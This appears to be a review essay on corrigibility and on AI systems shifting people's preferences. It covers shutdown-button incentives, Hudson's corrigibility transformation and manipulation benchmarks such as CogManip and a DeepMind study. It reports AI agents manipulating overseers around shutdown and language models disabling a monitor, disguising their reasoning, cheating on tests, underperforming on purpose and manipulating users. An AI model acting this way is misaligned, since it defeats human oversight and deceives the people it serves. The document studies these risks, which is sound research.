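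Soares and colleagues tried to state exact requirements for the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's goal should make it shut down if the button is pressed, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. It should have reason to create new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Apart from these requirements, it should pursue an ordinary goal, $U_N$.

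Manipulation now matters only through its effect on whether someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose an honest plan earns 10 points if nobody presses it, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. The agent could instead falsely reassure the programmers, which cuts that chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. With either kind of manipulation, the agent earns 9 points instead of 10 if nobody presses the button. The best plan depends on how many points the agent gets for shutting down after a press.

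| Points for shutting down | Honest plan | Falsely reassure | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

In the table, honesty is the agent's best choice only when shutting down earns as much as it could get by continuing. Making the two equal is the same rescaling that MIRI's researchers later described as fragile. Soares and colleagues knew of no goal that met all their requirements.

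Even a goal that met these requirements could allow an agent to change what its programmers want. Suppose $U_N$ rewards the agent for satisfying its programmers. The agent could teach them to be content with less. If this didn't affect the chance of the shutdown button being pressed, none of the requirements about the button would count against it, and the requirement to pursue $U_N$ would even favour it.

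Later work on the shutdown button has kept this focus. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares ways of making an agent indifferent to its instructions. Utility indifference compensates the agent when it receives a shutdown instruction. Causal indifference also removes the incentive to influence the instruction, and gives the agent reason to stay ready to shut down. Both methods protect the instruction, but not the principals' wants behind it.

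Carey and Everitt also define conditions under which shutdown guarantees that an AI does people no net harm. One is vigilance, meaning that people switch the AI off whenever they can expect its action to leave them worse off than shutdown would. A person whose wants have changed may stop being vigilant by their earlier standards without feeling any less careful.

### Whether a person's starting goals still matter

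One sign of manipulation is that a person's initial preferences don't affect what they end up choosing. If H would be buying pears by Friday whether H started the week preferring oranges, apples or pears, the assistant has probably determined the choice. People who start with different preferences will usually still make different choices after consulting an honest adviser.

A condition called non-obstruction turns a similar idea into a requirement. Let $V_P$ be how well a person who sets out with goal $P$ can expect to do, judged by $P$. An AI is non-obstructive for a chosen set of goals if

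$$V_P(\text{AI on}) \geq V_P(\text{AI off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in the set.}$$

Suppose H wants oranges and would have a 50% chance of finding some without an assistant. If an assistant praises pears all week and H stops looking for oranges, the chance falls to zero. This violates the condition because the assistant has obstructed H's original goal, and the condition applies to that goal even after H gives it up. If there were no oranges in town, however, the chance would be zero with or without the assistant, and the condition would allow it to praise pears all week.

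Whether an AI counts as non-obstructive also depends on which goals the designer includes. A doctor who talks a contented smoker into quitting obstructs the goal of smoking in peace. If it must hold for every goal, non-obstruction becomes very restrictive, like Carroll and colleagues' test that no version of a person should be worse off than if the AI did nothing.

### An AI with no other goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility an AI's only goal, instead of a limit on its other goals. Everything the AI does should empower its principal to understand, guide, correct and control it. It should accept shutdown or a new goal "without resistance, deception, or manipulation", explain its reasoning and flaws, and ask for advice before irreversible steps. If the principal asks it to maximise a company's profits, it should first ask over what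 period and within what limits.

Harms thinks that an AI with this goal would be easier to build than one with good values, for two reasons. Corrigibility is a simpler idea than human morality, so training is more likely to come close to it. And a nearly corrigible AI should let its makers correct its remaining faults, whereas an AI with almost the right values would defend those values. Potham and Harms call this second effect the "corrigibility attractor" and treat it as a hypothesis.

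Their proposal is unusually strict in that the AI isn't supposed to change its principal's views, even to improve them. They include short examples of right and wrong behaviour, intended for training. In one, a principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history to educate the principal. They mark this as a failure because the AI is pursuing a goal other than keeping its principal in control.

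This makes the AI dangerous in the wrong hands. Potham and Harms suggest certifying the people who act as principals, auditing how they use the AI, and adding technical limits that no command can override.

Harms's earlier formula penalised an AI for changing its principal's values. Potham and Harms (2025) leave the choice of formula open and plan to compare several kinds of training on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. They also plan to test whether a model gradually manipulates or disempowers its principal, and whether its corrigibility weakens over long use. Those tests would address slow influence directly, but the paper is a research plan and has no results.

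### Five ranked scores

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores, from most to least important:

1. **Deference.** The agent gains a point for waiting for a person's approval, and loses one for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gains a point if everything it says is true, and loses one otherwise.
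4. **Caution.** It loses points for changing the world as judged by a set of other measures that its designers choose.
5. **Usefulness.** It gains the ordinary reward for doing its task.

In Nayebi's proposal, the agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which reward waiting for approval, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and being useful. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in usefulness can outweigh a breach of the other four. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy always meets the first four aims and is as useful as possible within those limits. Another theorem bounds the probability of failure over many rounds when the agent has learned the scores imperfectly.

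An assistant could praise pears for a week without changing its scores for deference, switch access or truthfulness, because it would still ask H before buying anything, its off switch would still work, and every remark it made about wax on orange peel would be true.

The caution score could register the change, but only if the designers include a measure of H's preferences. With $k$ measures $u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(k)}$, each between 0 and 1, it is

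$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}\big[u^{(i)}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}\big[u^{(i)}\big] \right|.$$

Suppose there are four measures, and one of them is 1 if H prefers oranges and 0 otherwise. If the campaign cuts the chance that H prefers oranges from 80% to 20% and doesn't change the other measures, the caution score is −0.15. A tutor who changed a pupil's taste for mathematics by the same amount would get the same penalty, because the score depends on the size of a change but not on how it came about.

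Without such a measure, usefulness is the only score likely to change when H's taste changes, and it will rise if the designers measure it by how satisfied H is.

The one-round game also leaves out much of how conversation affects people. The agent's messages can affect whether a person approves an action, but they aren't among the inputs that determine the next state of the world. To represent preferences changed by conversation, designers would have to treat messages as actions, which the many-round version allows.

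The many-round version also measures gradual loss of control on a scale from 0 to 1. Each action raises this measure by an amount the designers set according to how risky they think the action is. A corrigible agent must not raise the expected loss of control above what it would be if the agent did nothing. The measure could therefore reflect slow influence on what a person wants, if the designers assigned a risk to persuasion.

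Checking an agent for slow influence is also difficult. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules. Checking it over a fixed number of steps is feasible, and his example is the thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) that safety testers typically examine. A change in someone's tastes that takes months of conversation could easily fall outside that window.

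### Rebuilding a goal so that it accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) presents a way to change almost any goal so that the AI has no reason to resist updates, including shutdown. Suppose an AI has to reach a target, and the direct route crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. A button off to one side disables the requests. If its designers forbid it to refuse requests, the AI detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it stays near the tile until it receives one.

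Hudson's transformation has three steps:

1. Let the AI refuse any update for free, so that it has no reason to spend effort preventing one.
2. Predict how well each action would serve the original goal if the AI refused updates.
3. Reward the AI at once for choosing an action, using that prediction whether or not it refuses updates, and add a small bonus for accepting them.

In symbols, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

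$$R_C = Q_G(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accepts updates}],$$

where $Q_G$ is the predicted value under the original goal $G$, $\delta$ is the bonus, and the bracket is 1 if the AI accepts updates and 0 if it doesn't. The AI cares only about its present reward, so it doesn't mind what happens to its goal afterwards. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the choices in the example look like this.

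| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing updates | 10 | 10.0 |
| Direct route, accepting updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refusing updates | 9 | 9.0 |
| Detour to the button, accepting updates | 9 | 9.1 |

With the transformed goal, the agent favours the direct route and still accepts updates, as the designers wanted. Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance as long as nobody sends an update.

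Hudson also tested the idea by describing the transformed goal in the prompts of three language models. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time if the prompt told them simply to pass the tests, and 1% of the time if it described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. But they cheated 92% of the time under the transformed goal, compared with 87% under the original one.

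This is the intended result, because the transformation preserves whatever the original goal favours, apart from resistance to correction. It would also preserve an assistant's incentive to change what someone wants. If Alice's assistant soothes her because this maximises her future satisfaction, the transformed assistant will soothe her too. It will also accept a better goal if its developer sends one, and has no reason to manipulate the developer to prevent this. But if Alice decides on updates, she may never send one, because she has come to approve of being soothed.

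Hudson separates the two problems similarly, noting that Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI should use, while the transformation is about allowing updates at all. Hudson also acknowledges that an AI may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect.

### Rules for models already in use

People who write rules for today's chatbots can't rely on a proof about the model's goals. They describe the behaviour they want and use training or regulation to get it, so their rules depend more on how a model influences people than on whether what people want has changed.

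Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to make all other guidance and training consistent with it. In the January 2026 text, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. They ask it not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and they treat it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

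A doctor who shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung would pass both tests, because the fear this causes is accurate and relevant and the doctor's purpose is obvious. An assistant that talks a shopkeeper out of moving his accounts by mentioning lost data would fail the openness test, because it could hardly tell him that it brought this up to avoid a difficult job.

Slow, well-meant influence is harder to catch with a disclosure test. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening, and each reply is kind, true and sensible. The chatbot would be comfortable disclosing all of them. After a year, he may have less wish to see other people, although no single reply was meant to cause this. The instruction to consider people's long-term wellbeing could cover his case, but Claude would have to notice a trend across hundreds of conversations and judge whether it was bad for him. Anthropic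 acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each rule has a level of authority. Users and developers can't override a small set of hard rules, but they can change a larger set of defaults. For instance, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to insult them as a joke. This gives some weight to consent, since a person could similarly ask a model to be pushy about exercise, but it doesn't settle whose consent counts if the pushing changes what the person would agree to.

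*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the February 2025 version of the Spec included a rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. That rule concerns people who use a model to influence others. The same version also told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of the model's own, for instance by hiding facts or emphasising them selectively. This second rule depends on whose purpose the influence serves, so it would cover the assistant that wanted to avoid moving the accounts, but not a model that changed its user's wants while sincerely trying to help.

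Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. But Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the ban applies only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

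A person persuaded to eat pears instead of oranges has suffered no significant harm. Alice's case comes closer to that threshold, since years of unhealthy eating could make her seriously ill. But her assistant may have said only true and comforting things, and a regulator would still have to show that it used a banned technique and that this impaired her decisions. The threshold also makes it hard to address influence that does each person very little harm but reaches millions. Akbulut and colleagues chose a lower threshold for their research partly for this reason.

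### Testing models on simulated users

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that a test could measure. Process harm comes from manipulative methods, whether or not they work, and outcome harm comes from the resulting changes in what people believe or do.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's use of manipulative strategies. It has 1,000 scenarios, 200 in each of five areas: emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, public issues, shopping and life planning. In each scenario, GPT-4o plays a user with a set personality and weaknesses. The model under test receives a hidden instruction about its main objective and talks to this user for four turns, writing private reasoning as well as replies. A second GPT-4o model reads both and scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies.

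The researchers tested 13 models across 13,000 conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 all averaged more than 30 out of 150. These were among the most capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 was just as capable and scored lower, so capable models aren't necessarily manipulative. The most common strategies were flattering feedback, tactical deception and deliberate underperformance. None of the models flatly denied facts, perhaps because ordinary safety training heavily penalizes this.

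Yue and colleagues also measured how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement, on an index from 0 to 1. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each area, the index fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were most strongly linked to lower resistance. Models used both mostly in the later turns, so a four-turn test may capture only the start of them.

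System instructions also affected some models. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy lowered its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41 points. Giving it goals such as prolonging the conversation or increasing the user's dependence raised the score by 0.70. The same changes had almost no effect on how well GPT-5.4's simulated users resisted.

CogManip's index records whether a simulated user, played by GPT-4o for four turns, gave up its position, so the benchmark doesn't measure lasting changes in what anyone wants. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be less predictable and resist in more complicated ways. The benchmark also defines manipulation as strategic influence towards a goal the manipulator already has. Reading a model's private reasoning helps to reveal a plan to exploit someone, but a model that changes people by accident has no such plan. A model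 can also reason in caring terms and arrive at harmful advice, as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did.

### Testing models on real people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their nine studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements in each country. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave an opinion again.

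About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five turns. In one version of the chat, the researchers told the model to win people over using specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but didn't ask for manipulation, and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

Participants could then act on their opinions, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The table compares the two versions of the AI with the cards.

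| Topic | Opinions | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did | More people were willing to sign a petition, with no detectable difference in donations |
| Investment | Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did | More people staked a bonus on their choice, with no detectable difference in requests for an adviser |
| Health supplements | The version told to manipulate reversed more preferences, but the other strengthened fewer than the cards did | No detectable difference |

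The researchers also had a language model look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. But the version that used more of these tactics often changed people no more than the other. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with smaller changes of opinion, while casting doubt on people's surroundings and maligning other groups were associated with larger ones. These are correlations, so the model might, for instance, have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

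The results differed between topics and between countries, especially between India and the other two. This is a reason to test a model wherever people will use it. Counting manipulative tactics seems to be a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people.

This study comes closer than CogManip to measuring a change in wants, because some participants said which of two supplements they would prefer and could pay to try it. But it measured their preferences straight after the conversation, with no follow-up. Asking them a month later which supplement they wanted would reveal little, because the researchers told participants at the end that the supplements, investment funds and charities were fictional.

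The study also gave the model a side to argue for, so it didn't test unintended influence. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among possible settings for future tests, and Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment with AI companions could serve as a template.
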